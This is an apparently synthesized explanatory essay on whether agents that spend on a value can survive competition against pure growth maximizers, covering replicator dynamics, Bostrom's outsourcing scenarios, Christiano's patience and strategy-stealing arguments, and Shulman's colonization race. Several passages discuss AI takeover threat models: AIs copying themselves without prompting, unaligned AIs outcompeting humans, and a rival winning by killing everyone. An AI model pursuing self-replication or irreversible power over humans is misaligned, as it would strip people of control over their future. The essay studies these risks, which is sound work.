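# Whether agents that care about a value can hold their own against agents that care less

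## What does it mean for caring to survive competition?

An agent that spends resources on something it cares about may grow more slowly than a rival that puts everything into growth, and may eventually lose most of its influence to that rival. An agent here is anything that pursues aims and controls resources, such as a person, a firm, a state or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Evolutionary biologists, economists and AI researchers have all worked on versions of this problem. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) used it to argue against the comforting belief that evolution, left alone, will keep producing better forms of life.

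Suppose two agents each start with 100 units of resources and earn 10 percent a year on what they own. One reinvests all its income. The other spends a fifth of its income protecting a weaker population that can offer nothing in return, and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 8 percent a year. After a century, the protector's share of their combined resources has fallen from half to about 14 percent, but it spends about 2,200 times as much per year on protection as it did at the start. Whether caring has survived depends on what counts as surviving and on what has to survive.

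*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay on how humans might fare among powerful AIs, illustrates the same choice with its author's experience in Factorio, a video game about building factories. The player needed oil, but the only oil fields in sight were in the middle of a colony of native creatures. The player left the colony alone and eventually found another field, after losing a lot of time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this contrast mathematically. An "aligned" AI gives up some of its resources to serve humans, while a "self-directed" one uses everything it has to replicate itself.

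### Caring, and paying for it

Caring about a value means wanting it for its own sake and being willing to give up resources for it. A firm that keeps a river clean only to avoid losing customers does not care about clean water in this sense. It can act like a firm that does care for a long time, but if keeping the river clean stops being profitable, only the firm that cares still has a reason to do it.

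In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs can help humans without caring about them. AI copies that share software and hardware can all fail together. If humans then restore the helpful ones first, helping works as a kind of insurance, and a lineage (a line of copies and their descendants) that gives some of its effort to humans can outgrow one that gives none. Once AIs can repair themselves well enough, the advantage disappears and so does the helping. Lo and Zhao assume nothing about motives, and their AIs need not reason about human welfare. So the helpfulness of an AI that depends on human support is poor evidence that it cares.

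The agent furthest from caring is the power maximizer, which wants growth and resources for their own sake. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the long-run consequences of advanced AI, calls such agents "locusts". An agent that gathers resources to make paperclips is not a locust, however ruthless it is, because at some point it wants to stop gathering and make paperclips.

How strongly an agent cares about a value doesn't determine how much it spends on it. A saver may care intensely and spend nothing for decades. Bostrom imagines a million people who would all like beings with a capacity for play, art and friendship to exist in the distant future. Each of them sees that one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and such beings disappear even though everyone wanted them to exist.

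How much ground an agent loses to rivals depends on how much it gives up, however strongly it cares. The cost of caring is the fraction of its growth that an agent gives up because of what it cares about, which is a fifth for the protector above. Counting only what the agent spends can miss part of this. The Factorio player gave nothing to the creatures on the oil field, but still lost a lot of growth by leaving them in peace.

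### The guard, the parent and the children

Carlsmith separates three things that people tend to conflate when they ask whether humans can compete: labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things valued. Suppose a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values. The parent's values would be served at least as well if a stronger or cheaper guard, or a machine, took over, but less well if the parent ran out of money for guards.

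In ordinary life, the same person often does the work, decides what it is for and lives off the proceeds. Advanced AI could split these roles. Carlsmith expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive in the long run, but does not conclude that human values must lose, since AIs might earn and fight on behalf of people, who then spend the proceeds as they like. Carlsmith also finds this picture strange, and suspects that a mind's values and abilities may not separate cleanly.

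Even so, the distinction shows that the protector falls behind because of what it does with its income. Both agents can hire the best labour, and the population under protection need not be able to compete at anything.

### Selection, and whether it applies to AI

Selection is a change in a population's make-up that occurs because some heritable traits go with faster growth or better survival. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three ingredients: individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and how fast they reproduce (differences in growth), and offspring resemble their parents in these respects (inheritance). Traits can be inherited by any route, including culture. Selection also doesn't require scarcity: two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster.

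Lewontin's review includes an example of competition between nonliving molecules. Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube and added a chemical that hinders copying. The ordinary molecule then doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the same trait was a large advantage in one environment and no advantage in the other. With the chemical present, the mutant also takes over quickly. If the two start out in equal numbers and copying continues at the same rates for 41 minutes, the ordinary molecule multiplies a thousandfold but ends up as less than a tenth of one percent of the mixture.

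AI systems can meet all three conditions for natural selection. Copies of a model come to differ through further training or when an agent rewrites its own code, they keep much of the original, and some get more computing power than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and counts commercial demand as one source of fitness because products that people want spread further and faster.

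Each ingredient has a weak point, though. On variation, *We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, a 2026 forum post, argues that high computing costs and the influence of earlier designs will confine developers to a tiny fraction of the possible AIs. A ruthless type of AI cannot win if nobody ever builds it. On inheritance, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that an advanced AI may design descendants that have little in common with it after a single generation. Caring could still be passed on, because a successor with a wholly new design could keep the old aims. A successor here means any copy, descendant, modified version or newly built agent that takes over an agent's resources.

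The sharpest dispute concerns differences in growth, because humans currently largely decide which systems multiply. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that selection does not by itself make AIs selfish. The outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, as when farmers breed tame animals. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong, since breeders of complex AIs can judge only outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite AI systems that have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they grant that evolution did not produce this ability. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. None of this yet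 shows that caring would lose. Self-copying is enough for a population to form, but caring declines only if the types that care also grow more slowly, and human breeders can make those types grow faster as long as they control reproduction.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to adapt. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed within each lineage, so the population changes only as better-adapted lineages spread, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Agent-directed evolution is the fastest when learning works well enough, but agents that redesign themselves this way choose variants by their own test. If that test rewards something other than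 growth, more searching only brings the agent to the wrong target sooner, and natural selection corrects the error slowly, if at all.

Lo and Zhao discuss mistakes, but an agent that screens its successors for kindness to a weaker population would be making the same "mistake" on purpose. It would get kind successors quickly, then face slow pressure from lineages that screen only for growth.

### Stable populations and stable agents

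Three notions of stability come up constantly in this debate, and two of them have confusingly similar names.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by switching alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses a small game to show that another strategy can still spread in a population at a Nash equilibrium. Two players who both choose A get 2 each, and every other combination gives each player 1. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to A alone still gets 1. In a population of B-players, the first A-player gets 1, the same as everyone else. Once there is a second A-player, the two get 2 each whenever they meet, so A spreads.

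The biologist John Maynard Smith closed this gap. Write π(x | y) for the payoff from playing x against y. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ:

1. π(σ | σ) ≥ π(μ | σ), so a mutant does no better against the incumbents than they do against each other;
2. if those two payoffs are equal, π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so the incumbents do better against the mutant than it does against its own kind.

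A population is evolutionarily stable if a rare rival type that enters it cannot spread. Equivalently, the incumbents do better than any mutant type whose share of the population is below some threshold. The definition does not guarantee that they can resist a rival that enters above that threshold.

The most aggressive behaviour is not always evolutionarily stable. In the Hawk–Dove game, two individuals meet over a resource. Hawks fight for it, doves retreat from hawks, and two doves share. If the resource adds 2 to an individual's payoff and an injury subtracts 4, the stable strategy is to play hawk half the time. If individuals play hawk more often than that, injuries are frequent enough that playing dove does better, and if they play it less often, hawks meet enough doves that playing hawk does better.

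The conditions can be applied to caring by treating growth rates as payoffs. In a world of protectors growing at 8 percent, a newcomer that reinvests everything grows at 10 percent, so Maynard Smith's first condition fails and the newcomer's kind spreads. If the protectors refuse to trade with the newcomer and this holds its growth to 7 percent, the condition holds and they are safe from it, at least while it is rare. The opening pair is a different and harder test, because the rival already owns half of everything.

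An agent is reflectively stable if it chooses to keep its values when it could change them. The wiki entry *Reflective stability* extends this to the building of successors and gives an example of an agent that isn't stable in this sense. An agent content with any result above some threshold would be willing to build another like itself, but it might equally approve a successor that pushes for the highest result possible, since that would also clear the threshold. An agent that wants only paperclips would build only agents that want paperclips, because any other kind would make fewer paperclips.

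Reflective stability is a property of a single agent, while evolutionary stability is a property of a population, so a reflectively stable agent can live in a population that is not evolutionarily stable. The protector might refuse every change to its values for two hundred years and still shrink to a fortieth of the combined total. Yudkowsky, in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, points out that many different sets of values can each be reflectively stable, so we can't use reflective stability to predict which of them will prevail. An agent can also care without being reflectively stable. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes AIs that still care about something subtle but would not mind if later generations cared less, and would use no resources to prevent it.

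### Three ways of losing

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". Agents that care may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while owning an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. This section adjusts his distinction slightly and adds a third case. An agent's share of resources can shrink, the absolute amount of what it values can shrink, or its behaviour can become the same as a power maximizer's, whatever it may still want.

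The opening pair shows the first kind of loss without the second.

| Years elapsed | Reinvestor owns | Protector owns | Protector's share | Protector's yearly spending on protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 50 | 11,700 | 4,700 | 29% | 94 |
| 100 | 1.38 million | 220,000 | 14% | 4,400 |
| 200 | 19 billion | 484 million | 2.5% | 9.7 million |

The share falls from row to row while the spending climbs, which is possible only while the total is growing. Once agents have claimed everything there is, a falling share means a falling amount. If the total is fixed at 1,000 units, a drop from 14 percent to 2.5 percent is a drop from 140 units to 25.

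Spending on protection also doesn't guarantee protection. If the danger to the weaker population comes from the reinvestor, the population's safety depends on how large that spending is relative to what the reinvestor owns. That ratio starts at one fiftieth and falls to about one three-hundredth after a century. Lo and Zhao reach a similar result in a model where the influence of AIs on humans grows as AIs become more abundant relative to humans. Selection can preserve some helpful behaviour among the AIs, but too little to prevent human extinction.

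Loss through changed behaviour is the easiest to overlook. Bostrom suggests that some agents may survive only by losing their inclinations or suppressing them permanently, and that a power that expects defeat may cut back on what it values before it is overrun. If the protector stopped protecting in the first year, it would hold exactly half of the total forever, and the population it used to guard would get nothing. From outside, it would look just like an agent saving up to protect more later.

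How much each loss matters depends on what the agent wants. Bostrom thinks it would be a disaster for rivals to use up resources that could have gone to something worthwhile, even if the agents that care survived in full numbers. That is right for an agent that wants as much as possible of some good thing. But an agent that wants one particular population to live in safety can be content with a tiny share, provided it is enough to keep that population safe. Bostrom also allows that agents with no such values could do good on balance by enlarging the total. For example, if the total grows from 200 to 5,000, an agent whose share falls from half to a tenth still ends up with more.

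## Why might agents that care less win?

A few lines of algebra show how fast an agent like the protector in the opening example falls behind. If caring puts the agent at only a small disadvantage, falling behind can take a long time.

### How fast the gap opens

Suppose resources compound at a rate r when an agent reinvests everything. After a time t, a full reinvestor that started with R₀ owns R₀e^(rt). An agent whose cost of caring is c grows at the rate (1 − c)r, so if it started with C₀ it owns C₀e^((1−c)rt). Dividing one by the other gives the caring agent's holdings relative to the reinvestor's:

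C/R = (C₀/R₀) · e^(−crt)

The reinvestor's resources double each time rt rises by ln 2, so after n doublings the ratio has shrunk to 2^(−cn) of its initial value. It has halved by the time n reaches 1/c. An agent that gives up 5 percent of its growth therefore loses half its relative standing after 20 doublings, and one that gives up 1 percent does so after 100.

| Cost of caring | Doublings until the ratio halves | Reinvestor's growth by then | Time at one doubling every 20 years | Time at one doubling a day |
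|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 32-fold | 100 years | 5 days |
| 5% | 20 | about a million-fold | 400 years | 20 days |
| 1% | 100 | about 10³⁰-fold | 2,000 years | 100 days |

The growth rate affects only how long the doublings take, not how many there are. An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year doubles roughly every 20 years. The last column is more plausible than it looks, since Bostrom thinks a population of digital minds could double in days or less.

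This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the cost is a fraction of growth, so it rises as the agent gets richer. If the protector instead spent a flat 2 units a year forever, that would be equivalent to setting aside 20 of its 100 units at the start. Its holdings would fall to 80 percent of the reinvestor's and stay there.

The other assumption is that large and small agents earn the same percentage on what they own. Suppose instead that each agent has its own opportunities and uses the best ones first, so that its income grows only with the square root of its holdings. The holdings of a protector that reinvests four fifths of its income then settle at 64 percent of the reinvestor's. The gap is no longer limited in this way if everyone can buy into the same investments, because a small holding then earns the same percentage as a large one.

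### The replicator equation

With more than two types, or with growth rates that depend on who else is around, the usual tool is the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978, and Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey what follows from it. In its plainest form it reads:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its growth rate, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate, weighted by each type's share. A type gains share when it grows faster than average and loses share when it grows more slowly. According to *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, the biologist R. A. Fisher had already proposed this rule for constant growth rates.

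The protector and the reinvestor are an example of that constant case. If x is the caring agents' share, the equation becomes dx/dt = −cr·x(1 − x). The share falls fastest when the two sides are equal, and slowly when either is rare. If full reinvestors start with a millionth of what the caring agents own, and caring slows growth by 5 percent (c = 0.05), the reinvestors must double about 400 times to catch up.

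Shares change only because of differences in growth rates. If one type grows by 1 percent a year and another shrinks by 1 percent, their shares change just as they would with growth of 10 and 8 percent. So selection continues even when the total stops growing. In the equation, a share never reaches zero, but the equation assumes an infinitely large population. In a finite population, a type that has become rare enough can die out by chance.

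When growth rates depend on the mix of types, competition between two types can end in three ways, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call dominance (one type drives out the other), coexistence (both persist in a stable mixture) and bistability (the winner depends on which type was common enough at the start). If caring slows growth by a constant amount, the result is dominance. With three types, each may beat one rival and lose to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, and their shares of the population may then settle down, cycle indefinitely or swing ever more widely. We therefore can't predict how a mixed population will end up just from knowing that reinvestors beat caring agents one-on-one.

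### Spenders and savers in economics

Economists have a similar result about households. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that patient households would eventually own everything. Patience here means giving later outcomes nearly as much weight as present ones. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved the conjecture for an economy with finitely many households that cannot borrow, showing that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the losing side always keeps something.

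The impatient households in this model still live on their wages. People would lack that fallback if they had only their labour to sell and machines did it better. Less patient agents can also keep some capital. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy that new agents with no wealth keep entering, and find that the most patient agents end up with everything in some cases but not in others.

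The comparison with impatient households supports the claim that steady spenders fall behind, but not the claim that agents that care must be steady spenders. A household may be impatient while caring only about its own comfort, and an agent that cares may be willing to wait.

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) present a model in which firms that maximize profit eventually fail. This is nearly the opposite of Milton Friedman's argument that markets drive out firms that fail to maximize profit. In the model, earnings fluctuate at random, and a manager decides how much to pay out to the owners and how much to keep. A manager who maximizes the discounted value of payouts builds capital up to a certain level and pays out everything above it, because beyond that point another dollar is worth more to the owners than to the firm. Since the firm's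 capital never rises above that level, a run of losses eventually uses it all up, and the firm fails.

A firm that pays out at a steady rate below its average earnings has some chance of surviving forever, because its capital can grow large enough to absorb any run of losses. If new firms are varied enough, after a long time nearly all the survivors will be firms that did not maximize profit.

Dutta and Radner studied firms' survival rather than their market share. Their profit-maximizing firm fails because it never grows past a fixed size. If a firm's purpose is to pay its owners, then the firms that do this best disappear, which fits the argument that agents that care less win. The surviving firms fit that argument less clearly, since they may keep paying their owners forever.

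### Minds that outsource themselves

Bostrom applies the argument to the things that make human life worth living. He calls agents "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing, if they keep their consciousness and their interest in things like art, play and friendship. Their rivals maximize fitness, doing whatever increases their own numbers and resources. He gives two scenarios in which the rivals win while the world keeps growing richer and more complex.

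In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", people learn to upload themselves by scanning their brains and running them on computers. The uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts can hire an arithmetic module, and others to speak for it or run its personal life. Some uploads prefer to keep doing these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out to those that hire modules. Eventually there may be plenty of wealth and intelligence but nobody conscious to benefit. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

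An upload that values doing its own thinking is in a harder position than the parent who hires a security guard, because it can't outsource the work without giving up what it values. The strength of the pressure to outsource would depend on engineering. Bostrom allows that modules might work well only when closely fitted together in bundles about the size of a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

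In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive, intense work. Humour, love, sport and dancing were part of a way of life that helped our ancestors reproduce, but under new conditions these things may just take time away from work.

These scenarios seem remote partly because humans are far from maximizing fitness. As Bostrom points out, people who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs, and few do. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. But an upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood. Without limits on copying, the population would grow faster than production until average income was too low for uploads to copy themselves often. Spending on a value would then be far more dangerous than in the growth model, because an agent that needs its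 whole income to survive can't give up a fifth of it.

The long record of evolutionary progress is weak evidence against such an outcome. Even if life died out on 99.9 percent of planets before intelligence evolved, observers on the remaining planets would still see a long record of progress in their own past. Bostrom does not claim that either scenario is the default, because he finds no strong reason for or against that view.

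*Technology will destroy human nature*, a 2012 essay, compares such minds to the RNA in another of Spiegelman's experiments. Spiegelman repeatedly moved copies of a viral RNA to fresh dishes stocked with raw materials. After 74 generations, the molecule had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because it no longer had to make a protein coat and shorter strands copied faster. The experiment shows how thoroughly selection can remove whatever doesn't help copying, but the experimenter supplied everything else the RNA needed. A mind in a complicated economy may need far more of its parts.

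### Rats, coffee growers and descendants

Agents may also give up a value to avoid being replaced. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes many such traps. In one, rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time on art. Their numbers grow until the island can feed no more. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of its members starve. Eventually no rats make art, and any sect that revives it soon dies out.

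Among the rats, one lineage displaces another. Alexander's garment maker faces the same pressure within a single career, and he responds by changing his behaviour. He might like to pay his workers more, but rivals who didn't would undercut him, so he keeps wages low and stays in business. Once every competitor has made the same sacrifice, the value is lost and none has gained an advantage. This can happen much faster than a shift in shares because no competitor has to outgrow another.

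Alexander also argues that things are not already worse because spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination all restrain competition. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to sell coffee that Americans want to drink and offer conditions that local people will accept. But if the growers find a pesticide that harms customers without their knowledge, or a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, part of that restraint disappears. Alexander expects technology to weaken these checks one after another.

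*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, attributes the essay's pessimism to an apparent assumption that everyone is completely selfish, and suggests that niceness would win if people were only 95 percent selfish. That may be a good reply about how people behave in a given trap, but it is weaker over many generations. If being 5 percent unselfish reduces an agent's growth rate by 5 percent, a fully selfish rival doubles in size relative to that agent every 20 times the rival itself doubles. The reply then needs a further reason why slightly unselfish agents would grow just as fast.

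In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly that they simply value having more descendants. Evolution has already selected humans to act roughly as if they valued this, at least in the environments where they evolved. But people don't hold it as an explicit goal, and instead have a tangle of habits and desires that they understand poorly. Hanson expects the explicit goal to win out because a simple, abstract goal is a better guide when conditions vary.

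He expects this of both biological and artificial descendants, under almost any social order that leaves room for selection. If mobs punish those who break their norms, selection will favour descendants who please the mobs. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over it. In both cases, these descendants would conform to have more descendants of their own, much as the firm in the earlier example keeps a river clean only to keep its customers.

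Hanson applies the same test to generosity. A useful bridge may benefit everyone, but if building it leaves the builder with fewer successors who share the same inclinations, there will be fewer such builders later. For the same reason, spreading one part of a culture is not enough to make it last. A person might make the colour purple more popular, but if purple doesn't help pass on the other traits that led the person to promote it, it will decline along with them.

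Hanson's prediction goes further than the growth model. Selection can only act on differences in behaviour, and an agent with different aims might behave just like one that wants descendants if it saw growth as the best way to achieve those aims later. The prediction therefore also requires that explicitly wanting descendants leads to better decisions than pursuing growth for the sake of other aims.

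He added a caveat to the essay. There may be many possible equilibria, and in some of them maximizing reproduction may also maximize something else worth having. For example, making art might be the best way to leave descendants in a society that refused to deal with anyone who gave up art. Hanson thinks such a situation could be hard to maintain for long, and that the equilibrium might drift towards other values.

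### What the argument assumes

The case for expecting agents that care less to win depends on five premises:

1. Agents pay the cost of caring while the competition lasts.
2. Successors inherit differences in caring.
3. Selection runs for enough rounds.
4. Caring brings no gain that offsets its cost.
5. Nothing ends the competition.

If an agent can postpone spending on what it cares about until the competition is over, it can grow exactly as fast as an agent that reinvests everything, so the growth model gives no reason to expect it to lose.

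A group can have far more children than everyone else and still shrink if most of those children leave it. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, whose members try to have as many children as possible. If they start at 2 percent of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they would pass half the population within three generations. But Alexander also cites an estimate from the movement's own side that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, an average of only 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay, fewer than the two needed to replace their parents.

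Caring can also persist if agents occasionally change their minds. Suppose resources compound at 10 percent a year and the cost of caring is 5 percent. If a thousandth of each side's resources passes to successors of the other type every year, the caring share levels off at about 16 percent instead of falling towards zero. More faithful copying would remove this protection. Bostrom expects advanced agents to be able to make nearly perfect copies, but points out that if some fitness maximizers exist at the start, their copies will be faithful too.

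The number of rounds of competition matters most when caring puts an agent at only a small disadvantage. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so an agent that started with one atom would own them all after about 266 doublings. If resources are measured in matter, an agent that grows 1 percent more slowly because it cares would by then still have about a sixth of its original size relative to its rivals. Agents can go on replacing or robbing one another after the last doubling. But if growth runs out and holdings are secure, an agent only slightly slowed by caring keeps a substantial share.

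Caring may also bring gains that offset some or all of the growth it gives up. An agent that gives up 5 percent of its growth can keep pace with a rival if its returns are about 5.3 percent higher, for example 10.53 percent a year instead of 10. Bostrom considers signaling as one possible source of such gains. Animals and people often show off qualities that are hard to see directly, as a peacock does with its tail, and art or play might survive as such a signal.

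He gives three reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and digital minds may not reproduce sexually. Auditors might be able to check an agent's qualities using fewer resources than any display would need to reveal them. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl ceremonies in which chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth. These doubts apply only to display, so caring might still help an agent in other ways, for instance by making others more willing to work with it.

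If something stops the competition, each agent's share stays roughly where it is. An agent whose caring makes it grow 5 percent more slowly than its rivals keeps about 71 percent of its original standing relative to them if competition stops after they have doubled ten times. A singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could stop the competition deliberately, though Hanson thinks halting evolution would sacrifice too much. Bostrom also describes how war might stop it. If agents can verifiably bind themselves to an alliance forever, rival coalitions will bid for members, and some eudaemonic agents may join the eventual winner on terms that keep them permanently safe, though agents outside that alliance would have no such guarantee.

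## Can a patient agent compete first and act on its values later?

The protector in the opening example falls behind because it spends on protection every year. If it instead reinvests everything for a century, as its rival does, each will own 1.38 million units. The protector can then spend about 138,000 a year on the weaker population without touching its capital, compared with 4,400 if it had spent on protection all along. Waiting doesn't slow the protector's growth, but it may do great harm to the population, which goes unprotected for a hundred years and might not last that long.

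### Selection for patience

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, built a general argument on this possibility. He was answering people who expect competition to drive empathy out of the world unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to prevent it. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent that cares about the far future, whatever it wants there, needs to survive and to own resources when that future arrives.
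2. It therefore has reason to gather and defend resources now, just as a power maximizer does.
3. Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot favour one of these two agents over the other, however much their aims differ.
4. An agent that cares mainly about the near future spends its resources sooner and has less left to shape what comes later.
5. Over time, influence therefore passes to whoever cares most about the far future.

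On this view, selection favours patient agents, whether or not they are selfish. Christiano imagines someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first person would be foolish to start making people happy while the rival expanded unchecked. They would do better to gather resources just as fast, or join with others to stop the rival, and create the happy people afterwards.

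Christiano gives examples from ordinary life. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually accumulate much of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. People who care what government will look like in a century will use their political influence on that, while others use theirs to win today's disputes. The investors are the best example because money keeps compounding whoever owns it, whereas children may reject their parents' aims, as happened in the Quiverfull movement.

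If the argument is right, many selfish desires will lose out. Somebody who wants only a comfortable life has no reason to leave anything behind, and Christiano expects preferences about what happens to oneself to die out eventually, at least if "oneself" is defined narrowly. But an upload that expects to live for a million years could be thoroughly selfish and very patient, and none of the argument's five steps implies that it would lose out.

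### Why history looks different

Few of evolution's winners so far look like patient planners. One of Christiano's explanations is that animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal to decide what to do today. They pursue much nearer goals, such as food and sex. Animals wouldn't reliably gather resources for a distant goal, so evolution produced animals that want the resources themselves. Christiano sees something similar in organizations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values.

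The other explanation is that reproduction copies values badly. Parents cannot choose what their children will care about. A foundation meant to last for generations has to hire new staff, and its values slowly move back towards those of the people it can recruit from. This unintended change of values, over time or between an agent and its successors, is called value drift. It undermines plans that take centuries, because a later generation may abandon them before they produce results.

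Christiano expects machine intelligence to remove both obstacles, since a machine could plan over long periods and its makers could set its values directly. In the comments on *Why might the future be good?*, a reader objected that this assumes that people will build such planners before much more evolution takes place, that they will give them altruistic values, and that the planners will hold their own against everything else people build. Christiano replied that he thought people would probably manage the transition, but put the probability well below 90 percent.

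The reader argued that the value-stable planners humans can build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if one of them could survive as a singleton. The reader added that many AI researchers seemed to prefer designs that mix heuristics and have no fixed long-term goal. Christiano thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

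The patience argument works against rivals that cannot plan, but it works less well against a competent planner that needs fewer resources to run because nobody worked to keep its values fixed. The argument depends on the assumption that keeping values fixed across an agent's successors takes few resources. It would also fail if a rival won an early, irreversible victory, because the patient agent would never reach the long run in which waiting helps.

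### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano returned to the idea in September 2019 in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which concerns unaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose aims conflict with those of people. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence", or power that its owner can later use for any purpose. If the AI would build factories, its human rivals can build factories too and decide later what to do with the output.

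The name comes from a proof technique in game theory. In some games, the first player is never at a disadvantage, because if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could use it. Applied to resources, the idea is that if people own nine tenths of everything and copy each successful move of an AI that owns the rest, they should still own about nine tenths at the end.

Christiano meant this as a premise for other arguments. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, pointed out that two claims are easily confused. One is that people can gain as much flexible influence as the AI. The other is that this influence would get them most of what they want. The first could be true and the second false if, for example, what they wanted was urgent.

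They also disagreed about people's impatience. Christiano suggested counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. If people care less about the long term than the AIs do, the AIs gain a one-time advantage, and after that the two sides can compete on equal terms. Dai thought this too glib, because a one-time loss can be very large. Suppose people own 90 percent of resources but set aside only a tenth of that for the far future, while the AIs set aside all of their 10 percent. People would then own only 47 percent of the resources set aside for the far future.

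Dai also doubted that an AI assistant could both defer to its user's short-term wishes and compete with AIs that plan far ahead. Christiano answered that the short-term wish could be broad, such as wanting the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of it. He was more worried that people would give their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Strategy-stealing can also fail in other ways. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* gives the example of games that both players can lose.

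### A race to the most distant galaxies

Waiting to act on one's values seems most promising when an agent needs to carry very little with it and the competition has a definite end. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, describes such a case. Two neighbouring civilizations begin to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with large numbers of people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start using resources to make lives go well.

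The Locusts and the Eudaimonians would both send out probes that land, build more probes and launch them. Each probe would need an AI to run it, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge. The Eudaimonians' instruction to create happy lives at the end might add a billionth to this data. It could even be just an order to obey later messages from home. The engines, fuel and machinery probably weigh far more than the data store, so Shulman estimates that the instruction might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would then fall about a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years. Accidents along the way, such as meteorite impacts, would make a bigger difference.

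This handicap isn't decisive, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach and so limits the race to some billions of light-years. In an endless universe, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. The result is similar in the growth model, where halving the Eudaimonians' relative standing would take a trillion doublings, but matter runs out after a few hundred.

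Shulman also argues that computers can limit value drift by comparing redundant copies of their instructions and correcting errors, which makes harmful mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

The race could still waste a great deal. Robin Hanson describes how colonists might "burn the cosmic commons", for example by dismantling whole solar systems to make a few probes slightly faster. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would do this too at first, wherever it gained them enough territory. As the universe filled up, extra speed would gain them less, and they could stop. The Locusts would have no such reason to spare anything. So the Eudaimonians might keep almost their full share of the territory, but the competition would have reduced the total.

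The first commenter on the post agreed with the reasoning but thought it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter worried that colonists might have to spend everything on defending what they had taken. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help the defenders. He conceded that the need for defence might spoil very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for a colder universe in which computation takes less energy, but said the Eudaimonians could then use up their resources quickly instead.

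The Eudaimonians know to stop competing when they reach the edge of the reachable universe. Most competitions have no such clear stopping point, so a patient agent may start acting on its values too early and fall behind, or keep waiting for a safe moment that never comes.

### Patient traders in a market

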